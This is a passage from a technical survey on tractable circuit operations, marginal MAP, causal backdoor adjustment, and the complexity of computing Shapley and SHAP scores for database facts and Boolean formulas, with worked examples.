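Algorithms built from these general operations can be fast in practice. On circuits learned from a DNA dataset, one such algorithm computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, in 65 seconds. A specialized program took 220 seconds, although it was up to ten times faster on smaller circuits.

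### Sums and maxima in the middle of a calculation

The analysis by Vergari and colleagues covers calculations that end with a sum. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) extended it to calculations with sums at any point, and to maximization. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2024) then generalized the framework to semirings, which are number systems with their own versions of addition and multiplication. Summing, maximizing and forgetting are then the same operation, aggregation, in three different semirings.

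The central condition is determinism with respect to a set X of variables, which also makes marginal MAP tractable when X contains the query variables. Aggregating over variables outside X preserves this determinism, but aggregating over variables in X can destroy it, as happens when summing over the root of a naive Bayes model.

The backdoor formula from causal inference is a case where the division works. It estimates the effect of a treatment x on an outcome y by averaging over a background variable z:

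p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(z) · p(x, y, z) / p(x, z).

To get the denominator, we sum over y. If the circuit is deterministic with respect to x and z together, it remains so after this sum, and we can invert it branch by branch. If it is also deterministic with respect to z alone, the whole calculation takes linear time, compared with quadratic time for an earlier algorithm.

Marginal MAP sums in one semiring and maximizes in another, and switching between them can go wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example

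(x AND y) OR (x AND (NOT y)).

We want the largest number of values of y that satisfy the circuit for any single value of x. The answer is 2, since both values of y work when x is true. A published algorithm treats the OR gate as a maximum and returns 1. The circuit is deterministic, but not with respect to x, because knowing that x is true doesn't rule out either branch. The algorithm's inventors had stated that determinism and a certain arrangement of the variables were enough to make a general class of two-level problems, including marginal MAP, tractable. Wang and colleagues prove that this class is #P-hard under those conditions, and that it becomes tractable if the circuit is also deterministic with respect to the outer variables.

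### Shapley values of database facts

Database researchers use Shapley values to measure how much each fact in a database contributes to the answer to a query. The players are the facts, and a coalition has value 1 if the query is true when only its facts are present. (Some facts can be fixed as always present.)

*Computing the Shapley Value of Facts in Query Answering* (Deutch, Frost and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with eight flights. The query asks whether one can fly from the United States to France with at most one stop. One flight goes directly from New York to Paris. Two flights go from the United States to London, and two go from London to Paris. Another two connect Los Angeles to Paris through Munich. The eighth flight, from London to Munich, is useless because any route that includes it has more than one stop.

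The direct flight makes a difference if the flights ahead of it in the random order do not already form a route. A polynomial counts these sets by size:

(1 + t)(1 + 2t)(1 + 4t + 2t²) = 1 + 7t + 16t² + 14t³ + 4t⁴.

The first bracket is for the useless flight, which may or may not be in the set. The second is for the Munich flights, which must not both be present. The third is for the London flights, which must not include both an arrival from America and a departure for Paris. The three groups share no flights, so we can multiply their counts. Applying the Shapley weights gives the direct flight a score of 43/105, or about 0.41. Each London flight on a valid route scores 23/210 and each Munich flight scores 8/105, so the scores of all the flights add up to 1.

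These scores are baseline SHAP scores of the Boolean formula that says which facts make the query true. The instance contains every fact and the reference contains none of the facts being scored, so no division is needed. Deutch and colleagues adapt the interpolation argument of Van den Broeck and colleagues to prove that, for every Boolean query, computing the scores reduces in polynomial time to computing the query's probability when each fact is present independently. A related method based on deterministic decomposable circuits, when given the formula, finished within 2.5 seconds for 98.67% of the answers in a movie database and 83.83% in a standard business benchmark.

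The opposite reduction is harder because the efficiency identity gives only the difference between the query's values with all facts and with none. Deutch and colleagues left this reduction open. Kara, Olteanu and Suciu (2023), in *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back*, proved that computing the scores is equivalent to counting satisfying assignments for any class of formulas in which we can replace a variable with an OR of new variables.

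We can recover a formula's counts of satisfying assignments from Shapley scores by adding copies of a variable. Suppose the formula has n variables and m_k satisfying assignments with exactly k ones. If we replace X_i with an OR of X_i and j copies, X_i can make a difference only if it comes before all the copies in the ordering. Adding copies therefore changes the Shapley weights but not the underlying counts. The scores for j = 0, …, n − 1 give n linear equations whose coefficients, after rescaling, are (j + k)!. The matrix of these coefficients is invertible, so we can solve for the counts. *When is Shapley Value Computation a Matter of Counting?* (2023) uses a matrix of the same form.

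Solving the equations gives d_k(i), the change in the number of satisfying assignments with k ones among the other variables when X_i goes from 0 to 1. Adding up over all the variables, we get

Σ_i d_k(i) = (k + 1) · m_{k+1} − (n − k) · m_k,

because each satisfying assignment contributes once for each of its ones and once, with a minus sign, for each of its zeros. One evaluation gives m₀, and the other counts follow one at a time. For X₁ AND (X₂ OR NOT X₃), an example from Kara and colleagues, the sums on the left are 1, 0 and 2. Starting from m₀ = 0, we find m₁ = m₂ = m₃ = 1, so the formula has three satisfying assignments.

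If the facts are uncertain, the opposite reduction, computing the probability from the scores, is easy again. *Expected Shapley-Like Scores of Boolean Functions* (Karmakar, Monet and colleagues, 2024) averages a fact's Shapley value over random databases, counting it as 0 when the fact is absent. For (A AND a) OR (C AND c), where A, a, C and c have probabilities 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the expected scores are 0.076 each for A and a, and 0.216 each for C and c. They sum to 0.584, the probability that the formula is true.

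### A complete classification for some database queries

A dichotomy theorem shows that every problem in a family is either easy or hard. For conjunctive queries that use each table at most once and ask only whether a match exists, one such theorem shows that computing Shapley values takes polynomial time if the query is hierarchical and is #P-hard otherwise. A query is hierarchical if, for any two of its variables, the sets of tables in which they appear are either disjoint or nested. The query R(x), S(x, y), T(y) is not hierarchical, because x appears in R and S, while y appears in S and T.

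*Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (Standke and Kimelfeld, 2025) extends this kind of classification to queries that return a number. The boundary depends on the operation that combines the query's answers into that number. Sums and counts are tractable for the widest class of queries, because the score for a sum is the sum of the scores for its terms. Minimum, maximum and the number of distinct values require a narrower class, and averages and quantiles a narrower one still. For every query outside an operation's class, some easily computed way of assigning numbers to the answers makes the scores #P-hard to compute. These results assume that the assigned numbers depend on only one table.

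There seems to be no published dichotomy theorem of this kind for SHAP. Marzouk and colleagues compare many combinations of value function, predictor and distribution but do not classify all of them. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) analyses the complexity of several kinds of explanation but also leaves other settings open. A classification may be difficult partly because both the predictor and the distribution can vary in SHAP, whereas a database query stays fixed while the data grow. A deterministic decomposable circuit and a Markov chain are each easy to handle but hard to combine, so a classification would have to describe how the predictor and the distribution interact.

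The three tests do not replace such a theorem. Wang and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, and the same is true of the division test. For example, a constant function has scores of zero under every distribution, however complicated D(S) is. Training tables with few rows and naive Bayes models with small integer log-likelihood ratios are less trivial exceptions. In both cases, 1/D(S) does not split into factors, but we can group the coalitions by a short summary and divide once per group.
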